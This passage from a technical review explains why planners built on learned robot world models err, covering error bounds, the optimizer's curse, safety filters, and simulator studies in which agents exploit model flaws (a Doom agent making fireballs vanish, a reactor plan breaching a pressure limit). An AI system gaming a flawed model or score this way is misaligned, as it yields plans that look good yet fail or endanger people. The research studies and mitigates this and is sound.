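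Suppose an agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. With γ at 0.99, the state's true value is 100. The model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. ε_T is therefore 0.02, because the predicted probability is 0.01 too low for the first state and 0.01 too high for the second. The value in the model is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, so the actual error is about 50, while the lemma's upper bound is 99.

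Lobel and Parr trace the gap to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a further share of the whole probability at every step, even after it has misplaced most of it. They keep track of how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, and arrive at

|true value − value in the model| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

In the example, this bound equals the true error of 50. Lobel and Parr use the same two-state construction to prove that no smaller bound is possible.

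The limit doubles for a planner, because the model may overrate the policy that looks best and underrate the one that is best. Choosing the wrong policy can therefore lose up to twice the error in value. In the example, that loss could reach 99.5 out of a possible 100, so misplacing 1% of the probability per step leaves almost no guarantee over a long horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from the training objective, because sharper analysis cannot tighten the limit much further.

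These bounds concern the worst error, while training reduces the average error. If a network predicts 9,995 of 10,000 recorded transitions perfectly and gets the other five completely wrong, its average error is tiny but its worst error is as large as possible. Nobody can measure the worst error over all possible camera images.

A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the model's error over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. A planner chooses those states and actions, so low average error on the recordings satisfies the lemma's condition only if the planner's imagined trajectories resemble the recorded ones.

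For deterministic predictors, ε_T also ignores how far the predicted state is from the true one. If LeWM's prediction is even slightly off, it puts all its probability on the wrong latent state. ε_T then equals 2, its maximum, and the lemma guarantees nothing. Asadi and colleagues avoid this by using the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the predicted probability would have to move to match the true distribution. Kearns and Singh also caution that their analysis assumes the agent observes the full state and excludes function approximation, such as neural networks. Planning from images with a learned network meets neither condition.

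### The optimizer's curse

The simulation lemma applies to every policy, but a planner picks the plan with the best score, and a model error may be the reason it scored best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect on decisions in general. Even when every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too favourable.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the short proof. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero.

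To see the size of the effect, suppose N plans are all equally good, and the model scores each with an independent error drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's score is then too favourable by an average of

N ∫ x · Φ(x)^(N−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. This is the integral for the largest of N draws in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022).

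| Plans compared | Average excess in the winner's score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

PlaNet compares 1,000 plans in a single round.

In this example the chosen plan turns out worse than predicted, but the planner loses nothing by choosing it, because all the plans are equally good. Regret becomes possible when some plans are worse than others. Suppose the model scores one good plan exactly, and every other plan is really 2 units worse but is scored with a random error of standard deviation 1. A single poor plan outscores the good one 2% of the time. With ten poor plans, at least one does so 21% of the time, and with a hundred, 90%. Searching longer makes the choice worse here, because it adds more poor plans that might be overrated and no better ones.

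*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average regret, measured in the planner's own cost, by 2σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the scale of the errors and N is the number of candidate plans. The bound assumes that the list of candidates is fixed in advance and that the errors average zero, rarely go far beyond σ and are independent of the plans' true quality. It is 6.1σ for 100 candidates and 8.5σ for the 9,000 that CEM scores per plan in the paper's main experiments. Halving the errors lowers the bound far more than halving the number of candidates, because N enters only through a logarithm.

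A cruder bound needs no probabilistic assumptions. If every score is within δ of the truth, regret is at most 2δ, because the chosen plan's score can be up to δ too high and the best plan's up to δ too low. *World Action Planner* (2026) proves a bound of this type, where δ is the model's error times the local sensitivity of a plan's value to that error, plus a term for ranking mistakes. The accumulation bound also gives a δ. If the score changes by at most K per unit of latent distance, regret in that score is at most 2K·e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

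Some differences between real planning and the textbook case make the optimizer's curse milder. One is that real plans are not equally good. With three options and errors of standard deviation 1, the average disappointment is 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their values are 1 unit apart, and 0.21 when they are 2 units apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) gave these figures in a correction to their original paper, which had shown the effect shrinking too quickly as the gaps grew.

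Candidate plans also share part of the model's error, and this part mostly cancels when the planner compares them. *CriticJEPA* (2026) shows that the extra cost of picking the wrong plan is at most the range of the errors across the candidates, which a shared error doesn't change. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested released versions of LeWM and DINO-WM and found that between 35% and 83% of the variance in the cost errors came from a constant that raised or lowered the costs of all of a state's candidates equally.

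Other differences make the problem worse. Errors are usually larger for unfamiliar actions, so the plans whose scores benefit most from error tend to use those actions. CEM then narrows its search around the highest-scoring plans, which breaks the assumption of a fixed list of candidates. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their formula as a prediction to test rather than a guarantee.

In tests, the problem appeared in some environments but not in others. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the planner's cost was first applied to the outcomes the simulator produced. It separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Applied to the model's predictions of the same outcomes, it scored only 0.54. In 17 of 20 failures on Push-T, the search had instead failed to find a good plan, since the cost was lower for a known working plan than for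 any recorded candidate.

A planner's predicted return can be too high for reasons other than exploitation of the model's errors. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predicted return exceeded the return it received, by about 2 at a horizon of 10 steps and about 2.5 at 30. The paper attributes the gap to a value estimate that the training method is designed to set high, and finds no evidence that a planner using gradients exploited the model more than one using random sampling.

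### Coverage: errors on rarely recorded actions

The bounds so far treat e or σ as given. For a model trained on fixed recordings, the size of the error depends on what the recordings contain. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, the paper that introduces a method called CURE, restate a bound that makes this explicit:

regret ≤ ε · ‖w* − w‖ + 𝔼[ û(best action) − û(chosen action) ]

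The first factor, ε, is the model's typical error in predicting how good an outcome will be, calculated as a root mean square over the recorded clips. Before averaging, Kim and colleagues subtract the error common to all actions in a scene, because it does not affect the ranking of those actions.

The second factor measures how much the *coverage weights* of the planner in use, w, differ from those of a perfect planner, w*. A planner's weight for an action is the probability that the planner takes it, divided by the probability that whoever made the recordings took it. If the planner always takes an action that appears in one clip in 200, the weight is 200. The double bars denote the root mean square of the difference over the recordings. The factor is zero if both planners choose alike, and large if they differ on actions that the recordings rarely contain.

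The last term is the *predicted loss*, in which û is the model's estimate. It measures how much lower the model scores the chosen action than the truly best one. It is never positive for a planner that always takes the highest-scoring action, but it can be positive for one that gives up some predicted gain to stay close to the recorded behaviour.

The bound assumes that the clips are independent and that no hidden factor influenced both the recorded action and its outcome. It also assumes that a plan is one choice from a set of actions and that the model predicts its outcome as a whole.

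In the doorway example, suppose 995 of 1,000 clips show the robot driving through the doorway and five show it driving at the wall. Driving through the doorway has a value of 1, and hitting the wall has a value of 0. The model predicts the doorway clips perfectly, but for the wall it predicts a value just above 1. Its average error over the recordings is only about 0.005, but the planner chooses the wall every time. Its regret is 1, the worst possible.

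The bound accounts for this. The root-mean-square error is √0.005, or 0.07. (For simplicity, this calculation doesn't subtract the shared error; the bound holds either way.) The wall has a weight of 200 for this planner and 0 for the perfect one, which makes the second factor about 14.2. Multiplying the two factors gives a limit on regret of 1.0. If half the clips had shown the wall, the second factor would have been 2, and the same root-mean-square error would have limited regret to 0.14. If no clips had shown the wall, the weight would have been infinite and the bound would not have limited regret.

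Recordings cover a smaller share of possible plans as the plans get longer. If a plan has five actions, and the demonstrator chose each one independently 10% of the time, the whole sequence appears in about one in 100,000 recordings. A world model can still predict the outcome of such a plan by combining single steps from different recordings, but its errors then accumulate along the rollout.

The usual latent distance does not keep a search near the recordings. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, show one Push-T search with LeWM in which CEM lowered the predicted cost to 4.40, below the 4.75 of the expert's actions. By then, its largest action was 2.3 times the expert's largest. This single example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

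Kim and colleagues estimate the terms of their bound from data to decide when to trust a plan. Other researchers subtract an uncertainty penalty from each plan's score. Both approaches depend on recognising poor coverage before the robot acts.

### Better predictions, worse plans

A model that predicts more accurately can still produce worse plans, because training reduces prediction error but planning depends on ranking the candidate plans correctly. Researchers call this difference *objective mismatch*. Suppose the planner picks the plan with the smallest predicted latent distance to the goal, and the true distances are 1.4 for plan E and 3.2 for plan D. One model predicts 6.4 for E and 8.2 for D. Both predictions are off by 5, but the planner still picks E. A second model predicts 2.4 for E and 2.2 for D. Both predictions are off by only 1, but the planner picks D, which ends farther from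 the goal.

An exact form of the simulation lemma in Jamieson's lecture notes has the same implication for rewards. It weights each transition error by the value of the states involved, so confusing two states from which the agent can earn the same total reward doesn't affect the predicted total.

Lu and colleagues tested how much the mismatch matters. They saved the last batch of plans from a CEM search, executed each one in a simulator, and checked which plan each model would have picked. The plans were the same for every model, so a better search could not explain any difference. Further training lowered prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but it significantly improved the choice of plan in only seven.

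In two of those combinations, prediction error fell by 23%, but the effect on planning differed. For DINO-WM on Push-T, the reduction closed half the gap to a planner given the true outcomes. For LeWM on the cube task, the quality of the chosen plans did not change. Training altered 80% of the choices, but 13% got better, 16% got worse and the rest made no difference.

The researchers then isolated the part of the error that can change the order of the candidates. They shifted and rescaled all the predicted costs to fit the true costs as closely as possible, which cannot change the ranking, and called the remaining error the *decision-relevant residual*. Regret, measured in latent cost, is at most twice the largest remaining error. On separate test cases, reductions in the residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in the choice of candidate, compared with 0.61 for reductions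 in prediction error.

The 18 combinations come from only six starting models, so the gap between the two correlations is less certain than it looks. Prediction error was still informative, so the result doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant. It helps explain why Singh's least accurate version of LeWM could plan best for distant goals. The bound also applies only to latent cost. Where latent distance is a poor guide to the real goal, as You and colleagues found in TwoRoom, a planner can have no regret in latent cost and still fail.

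### What replanning and short rollouts change

The accumulation bound may matter less in practice because few robots carry out 25 predicted steps blindly. With replanning, a new image resets the error to zero after each action or block of actions. Shortening the horizon helps even more in theory. At a sensitivity of 1.2, cutting the rollout from 25 steps to five lowers the bound from 472e to 7.4e. Asadi and colleagues note that shorter planning horizons can make an inaccurate model more useful.

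The objection is right about accumulation, which is a good reason not to read 472e as a forecast. But a planner that executes only one action still chooses it based on the end of the whole rollout, where the error has already built up. Shortening the rollout also has a drawback, because it leaves out later events, and the planner then has to rely on a value estimate or on the distance to a goal that is still far away.

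Replanning doesn't remove the optimizer's curse, since every new search picks the plan whose error most inflates its score. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports signs of this in simulated robot tasks. In some of them, searching harder lowered even the planner's own estimate of the executed episode. The paper's interpretation is that the planner kept choosing plans that looked good at planning time but no longer looked good once it replanned. The errors were in a reward learned from preferences, not in predicted motion, but selection affects both in the same way.

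Replanning can also fail when the model keeps making the same error. If the model predicts that the robot can drive through the wall, the robot tries, is blocked, and the next search starts from almost the same image. Unless somebody retrains the model, that search is likely to choose the wall again.

### Which bounds apply to safety constraints

The accumulation bound carries over best, because it limits the error at every step and not just at the end. If a planner can compute how far each predicted latent state is from the nearest one that breaks the constraint, it can accept only plans that keep this distance larger than the bound. The real path is then safe at each predicted step, provided that e is the worst error along that path and the latent state shows whether the constraint holds. The latent state does not show whether a motor is overheating, for example. LeWM also predicts the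 state only once every five actions, so the check would miss a brief collision between predictions. If the required distance is 472e, the planner will probably reject nearly every plan.

The simulation lemma also applies to the expected total penalty for violations if that penalty replaces the reward. It can also bound the probability of a violation if the first violation is treated as a state that the robot never leaves. By Lobel and Parr's overlap argument, a model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability per step can misjudge the chance of a violation within 25 steps by up to 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22 percentage points. A plan with a predicted risk of zero could therefore injure somebody in about one run out of five. As before, the 1% limit must hold in every state.

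Bounds on regret do not guarantee safety, because the best plan under a score that ignores collisions may include one. The coverage bound is also an average over scenes, so it can be small even if the robot fails every time a person stands in the doorway. Adding a large penalty for collisions to the score does not solve this, because the penalty also multiplies every error in the predicted chance of a collision.

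An error shared by all candidate plans hardly affects which one the planner chooses, but it can make an unsafe plan appear to satisfy a safety constraint. If the model overestimates the robot's distance from a person by 20 centimetres in every plan, the ranking stays correct, but the robot can still hit the person.

The optimizer's curse also applies to constraints, because a planner that picks the fastest plan among those it predicts to be safe selects for errors in that prediction. Suppose 100 of the candidates are unsafe shortcuts, and the model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly predicting that each one is safe. There is then a 63% chance that at least one passes, and the planner will probably pick it because shortcuts tend to be faster than the safe plans.

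## What images and latent states leave out

The bounds that carry over to safety constraints require a latent state that shows whether the constraint holds. The latent state can lack this information because the camera never recorded it, as with a motor's heat, or because the encoder dropped it, as can happen with a small obstacle on the floor. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish a latent state that is sufficient for the task, because it predicts the reward, from one that is sufficient for safety.

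### Same latent state, same decision

Let g be the camera, which turns the true state s into an image, and let E be the encoder. A latent-space safety filter is a rule r that maps a latent state and a proposed action a to "accept" or "refuse". Suppose the doorway is clear in state s₁ and a person stands in it in s₂, but both states produce the same latent state z.

1. E(g(s₁)) = z and E(g(s₂)) = z.
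2. The filter's answer is r(z, a) in the first state and r(z, a) in the second.
3. These are the same rule with the same inputs, so the answers agree for every action.
4. Driving forward is safe in s₁ and harmful in s₂, so one of the two answers is wrong.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that the argument covers anything computed from the latent state z and the action a, including a predicted chance of collision or a check on the model's own prediction errors. A bigger network doesn't help if it reads only z. They also distinguish what the encoder drops from what the camera misses. If two states produce the same image, g(s₁) = g(s₂), every encoder gives them the same latent state, so a second encoder can recover only what the first one dropped.

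Watching for longer helps only if the missing fact eventually affects the latent state. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, simulated a case where it never does. A cart balances a pole on a track that extends 2 metres to each side of the centre, and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and turning speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on how hard the controller pushes the cart but not on where the cart is, so a latent model can predict it exactly. Two runs began with the same pole angle, but one cart started at rest in the middle and the other started 1.5 metres off centre, moving at half a metre per second. The latent states and the pushes were identical throughout, yet the second cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the first after 9.0 seconds, at the other end. Between those times, no monitor of latent states, actions or prediction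 errors could have distinguished the cart that had left the track from the one still on it.

A missing fact is less serious if its effect on safety is limited. Let h(s) be the true safety margin, such as the distance to the edge of the track, and let φ(z) be a margin computed from the latent state. For each z, pick one reference state and make sure that φ(z) is no larger than its true margin. The *fiber defect* D(z) is the furthest that h can fall below the reference among all reachable states with the same z. Then

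h(s) ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

and a latent state with φ(z) ≥ D(z) is safe whichever of those states is the real one. If the hidden quantity dies down by itself, D is finite and the robot pays for its ignorance with extra distance. If the quantity can grow without limit and safety depends on it, as with the cart's position, D is infinite and no margin is large enough.

### Facts the camera never records

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) name two forms of this problem. In an *estimation gap*, the sensors do not show whether the robot is breaking the constraint now, as when a colour camera shows a pan but not its temperature. In a *prediction gap*, the camera would show the violation once it happened but gives no warning, as when a robot tips an opaque bottle that may be full. A learned latent state may contain nothing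 that corresponds to temperature, whereas an engineer who lists the state variables by hand knows to include it and can track a range of plausible values.

They propose a test that needs only labelled recordings. Let Y be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X the observation. The *mutual information* between them is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation and H(Y | X) is what remains afterwards. Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes. The researchers estimated a lower limit on this share with a simple classifier that reads the encoded observation. On recordings of a pan of wax that must not overheat, the share was 22% for colour images and 80% for infrared ones. The classifier's accuracy hid most of that difference, at 87% and 97%, because most of the recorded moments were safe and a classifier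 can be right about those without ever detecting overheating.

We can't tell from a low share whether the image or the encoder lost the information, because the classifier reads the encoder's output and not the raw image. A high share can also mislead, because the test measures only knowledge of the present. For the bottle, colour images removed 96% of the uncertainty because a spill is easy to see once it has started. Finding gaps in prediction requires a separate check on rollouts.

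If the camera can't detect a property such as temperature, more training on the same images can at best teach the encoder to use indirect signs, such as patches of melted wax. Memory of earlier images may help, since a pan that has stood on a hotplate for ten minutes is probably hot. If neither is enough, the robot needs another sensor.

### Why an encoder drops what the camera saw

An obstacle of 4 by 4 pixels covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 image, or 0.4%. Suppose a decoder draws bare floor in its place and gets each of the 16 pixels wrong by 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The squared errors add up to 4. An error of 0.03 in each of the other 4,080 pixels, too faint for most people to notice, adds up to about the same. Removing that faint error therefore lowers the reconstruction loss about as much as drawing the obstacle correctly.

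*Dreaming* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2020) presents five simulated robot tasks in which Dreamer failed to encode small or thin objects that the task depended on, and calls this failure *object vanishing*. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes the same failure when the background is distracting, and gives the example of the ball in a ball-and-cup game.

An encoder can leave out the obstacle without adding to the latent-prediction loss, because neither the prediction nor its target then contains the obstacle. SIGReg doesn't prevent this, because variation of any kind satisfies it. If the encoder includes a stationary obstacle, the model can predict it perfectly, so the loss doesn't favor either encoder.

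*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tests latent prediction on images of a dot moving over a noisy background. Latent prediction captured the dot's location at least as well as reconstruction did when the noise changed at every step, but it failed when the noise stayed fixed. The model can encode fixed noise instead of the dot, because a fixed pattern is the easiest thing to predict and differs enough between recordings to satisfy a penalty on collapse.

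LeWM has a similar fault in a task with two balls, which Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) describe in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*. A white ball bounces by itself, and the agent has to steer a red ball to a target. The distance between two latent states had a rank correlation of 0.42 with how far the white ball had moved, and −0.01 with how far the red ball had moved. The agent planned four steps ahead and succeeded in 1.1% of trials. The researchers then trained LeWM with an added small network that predicted the balls' positions from the latent state, and success rose to 92.4%.

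The correlation measures only distances, so the latent state may still encode the red ball's position, as it did the dot's in TwoRoom. That doesn't help a planner that scores plans by latent distance, but a safety classifier might still be able to detect the position. The success rate depends only on where the red ball ends up, so it doesn't show how often the two balls collided, although the task was to avoid collisions. The remedy also requires someone to list the objects that matter.

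Latent states can also lose information about speed. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple simulated machines and then tried to read physical quantities out of the latent states. Their baseline was the error of a readout trained on shuffled answers. Position errors were 0% to 7% of this baseline in most conditions, and velocity errors were 3% to 22%. The velocity errors were much larger for models that learned from images than for models that received the true state. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could still earn high rewards with inaccurate rollouts, so high rewards don't guarantee accurate predictions. A braking robot depends on its speed estimate because speed determines how far it travels before it stops.

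### Losing the unstable part of a motion

A motion is *unstable* if a small deviation grows unless a controller corrects it, as with a pole balanced on end or a robot walking on two legs. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proved that the loss LeWM uses can reach its minimum even if the encoder discards every unstable part of the motion.

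Their smallest example shows how. In suitable coordinates, the state consists of two numbers, p and q, and the action a pushes both:

next p = 1.25p + a
next q = 0.85q + 0.6a

Left alone, p grows by a quarter at each step and q shrinks. Let the encoder keep only a rescaled q, so that z = c·q. Then

next z = 0.85z + 0.6c·a

A predictor can learn this exactly, so the prediction error is zero. If q follows a bell curve in the recordings, the right choice of c turns it into the standard bell curve, so SIGReg is also at its minimum even though the latent state contains no information about p.

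Two starts with the same q, one with p = 0 and the other with p = 0.01, have the same latent state, so any controller that sees only z chooses the same action in both. The latent states and actions then stay identical at every later step. But the difference in p grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, reaching about 8 after 30 steps, so no such controller can bring both back to zero. For linear systems like this one, Toso and colleagues prove that a controller can stabilise the machine from latent states exactly when every part of the motion that does not die out by itself can be inferred from those states.

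The proof shows that such an encoder is one of the best solutions, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The recordings can make that outcome more likely. A controller that keeps a robot upright seldom lets it tip far, so the data contain little variation in the unstable direction. In the researchers' test of this example, the typical starting deviation was 30 times smaller along the unstable direction than along the stable one. The trained model got the unstable direction badly wrong, and the controller built on it failed.

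Their remedy, *endpoint inverse dynamics*, adds a network D that sees the first and last latent states of a clip and has to work out the H actions in between:

L = (1/H) Σₖ ‖ D(z₀, z_H)ₖ − aₖ ‖²

If the encoder dropped a direction in which actions move the state, different action sequences could end in the same latent state, and D could not distinguish the sequences. Toso and colleagues prove that, for linear systems and sufficiently varied actions, an encoder with zero loss keeps every direction in which actions can move the state within H steps.

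On a simulated cart and pole, a controller derived from a linear approximation of the latent model succeeded in all ten trials with the remedy and in none without it. This is limited evidence for the remedy, because CEM with replanning balanced the pole in all ten trials with or without it, so training with SIGReg had kept enough information for a search. The encoder also received the cart's and pole's true positions and speeds alongside the images. The results for a simulated walker are more convincing because a variant of CEM did the planning. The walker covered an average of 9.2 metres with the remedy, less than 0.7 metres without it, and 14.4 metres when the planner used the simulator itself. All of these figures come from ten trials and one training seed.

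The remedy can't restore information that a frozen encoder leaves out. With DINOv2 features, none of the training methods produced a linear controller that balanced the pole. With another frozen encoder, iBOT, one method succeeded in every trial. But when the researchers withheld the measured positions and speeds from three iBOT models, every controller failed in every trial. This fits the finding that image encoders capture speed poorly.

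The theorem also doesn't cover walls or other fixed obstacles, because it applies only to things the robot's actions can move.

### A maze with a block in a random place

The world model in the study by Mootz and colleagues learned with this loss. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze, and in each episode a block appears in one of seven places. The encoders receive two successive images of 64 by 64 pixels, plus the ball's position and velocity. Only the images show the block. An action consists of five pushes, and if the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. A *hazard* is an action that makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either during the pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards. The data are 3,000 episodes of random actions, and about one in six of these actions is a hazard.

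The researchers compared three latent states on which to build a filter:

- The *planner latent* comes from the world model, trained without safety labels.
- The *jointly trained latent* comes from the same design, with a loss added for predicting whether an action is a hazard.
- The *safety latent* comes from a separate small encoder trained only on the safety labels, while the planner keeps using the original model.

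Measuring how much caution each latent state forces on a filter meant grouping similar states, because two recorded moments almost never have exactly the same one. Latent states were sorted into 100 groups and actions into nine, which gives 900 *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

Suppose there are three cells. The first holds 60 safe actions and no hazards, the second 30 safe actions and four hazards, and the third ten safe actions and one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse the second and third cells, which hold 40 of the 100 safe actions. It can accept the first cell, so the overlap, here 40%, is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse.

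A real filter can make different decisions within the same cell, so the researchers also trained the same kind of classifier on each latent state. They used held-out data to set its threshold so that it would accept about 2% of hazards. Finally, they built 600 *scene pairs*. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball, goal and action. Only the block's position differs, which makes the action a hazard in one scene and safe in the other.

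| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The filter on the planner latent made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It rejected both in 484 pairs, blocking a safe action each time, and accepted both in 116, allowing a hazardous action each time. It still met its 2% error target because the target is an average over all hazards, and the ball's position alone is enough to predict most collisions with walls. A filter can therefore meet its overall error target while being nearly unable to detect one kind of hazard.

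The overlap is useful for ranking latent states but not for predicting refusals. Its value depends on the size of the cells. With 200 groups of latent states instead of 100, it fell to about 85% for the planner latent and 37% for the safety latent, and it would be zero for any encoder if every recorded action had its own cell. Refusals also depend on more than missing information. The same classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the full true state, which includes the block's position. It refused fewer with the safety latent, so part of that latent's advantage must come from presenting the facts in a form that a small classifier can use.

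The researchers then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The goal was reachable in 109 of them, and the first two columns cover those 109 episodes.

| Filter | Goals reached | Neither goal nor contact | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
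| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety latent, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter, and episodes that ended in a contact fell from 48% to 7%. But that was the highest contact rate of the three learned filters, because of the wall contacts. The jointly trained latent had the fewest contacts, mostly because its filter kept the ball from making progress. Which filter is best depends on how bad a stalled robot is compared with a collision. The differences in contacts are also uncertain, since 6% of 150 episodes is only nine. The safety latent's classifier in this test was different from the one in the first table and slightly worse at telling the scene pairs apart (79%).

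The planner latent kept almost no information about the block. The typical latent distance between the two scenes of a pair was about 1/80,000 of the distance between unrelated scenes. The set-up probably encouraged this, because no action can move the block and the encoder received the ball's position and velocity directly, so the model could predict well while nearly ignoring the images. A model that learns from images alone might keep more of the scene, although LeWM's failure with the red ball suggests that it won't always do so.

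It is less clear why adding safety labels to the world model's training did so little. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) proves that an extra loss trained jointly with latent prediction can stop an encoder from merging observations that are not equivalent. The experiment with a position loss for the red ball supports this idea, as does one in *Latent Safety Filters*, which trained 30 pairs of encoders for the cart and pole, with and without a loss that required the cart's position to be recoverable. The loss cut the median estimate of the fiber defect from 0.80 to 0.03, though the latent model's error was, if anything, slightly larger. Those encoders compressed four true state variables, not images. In both experiments the extra loss used a position as its target, which is more detailed than the yes-or-no label in the maze. The separate safety encoder also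 learned from labels, but it was trained without a prediction loss, and it was a convolutional network while the others were transformers. The study can't show which difference mattered, and it trained the planner latent and the jointly trained latent only once each.

All of these results come from one maze and one world model. The 2% rate applies to random actions like those in the recordings, but a planner chooses actions by searching and may propose hazardous ones that the filter misses more often.

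## Simulator experiments on planners that exploit the model

Predictions made from a latent state can be wrong even if the state contains all the relevant information. Simulators are well suited to studying how these errors affect a planner's choices, because a researcher can execute a plan, compare the outcome with the prediction, then reset to the same starting state and try another plan.

### An agent that made fireballs vanish

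*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known early case. The agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a world model on them to predict the next latent state and whether the player dies. They then trained a small policy entirely inside that model.

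In some games during early attempts, the agent moved in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move so that it disappeared. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the policy received the model's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find moves that manipulate the model.

To make the model harder to exploit, the researchers made its predictions more random. The model predicts a probability distribution for the next latent state, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how widely draws from that distribution vary. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

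| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents survived almost the full minute in the model but did no better in the real game than an agent acting at random. At 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, so the agent didn't need a trick to survive there. At 1.15, the agent survived longer in the real game than in the model. With still more randomness, the model became too hard to learn from. The researchers could identify the best temperature only by testing the agents in the real game. Such tests are harmless in Doom, but on a physical robot each one could do damage.

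*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a policy trained in a world model to pick up a box with a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. When the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose, the predicted box jumped into its grasp. The researchers corrected the error by running the policy on the real robot, recording what happened and retraining the model on the new data, so a physical robot had to carry out the exploit before the model could be fixed.

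### Searching longer for a worse plan

A policy finds flaws over many imagined games. A planner can find them while choosing a single action.

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) showed planners exploiting models that predict measured quantities such as joint angles, not images. One task was to make a simulated two-legged runner go as fast as possible by controlling six joints. As a gradient-based planner refined its plan, the predicted return stayed high while the true return fell. A planner using the cross-entropy method (CEM) exploited the model less. On a cart and pole, which has only one control, neither planner noticeably exploited the model.

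Boney and colleagues also report a rare case in which exploitation broke a safety limit. They trained a model on about half a million steps of a simulated chemical reactor and used a planner to raise the reactor's output quickly. The plan changed the valves abruptly. When they ran it in the simulator, the outcome differed greatly from the model's prediction, and the pressure rose above the limit at which the plant must shut down.

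*CriticJEPA* found a milder version of the same pattern in a world model that learns from images. Its gradient-based planner refined plans from 720 starting points. The distance between the executed outcome and the goal fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted distance kept falling. The gap between the predicted and executed distances nearly doubled over the search, from 8.6 to 16.7.

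The most systematic study is *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026). It compares planning to a known attack on image classifiers, in which an attacker adjusts an image until the classifier labels it a cat with very high confidence, although it looks nothing like one. In planning, the actions correspond to the image and the predicted cost to the classifier's score.

The main test used DINO-WM on Wall, where a dot has to get through a door into the next room. The planner was CEM, run for 30 iterations with 300 action sequences in each. After every iteration, the researchers executed all 25 actions of the current plan in the simulator without replanning, then reset the simulator. They did this for 148 pairs of start and goal.

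Success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30. It fell to 28% when the researchers ran the search for 60 iterations. The predicted cost kept falling over the 30 iterations, so the plans' scores kept improving even after their success rate began to drop. The effect was much smaller with LeWM, where success fell from a peak of 68% to 64% on the cube task and from 80% to 77% in TwoRoom.

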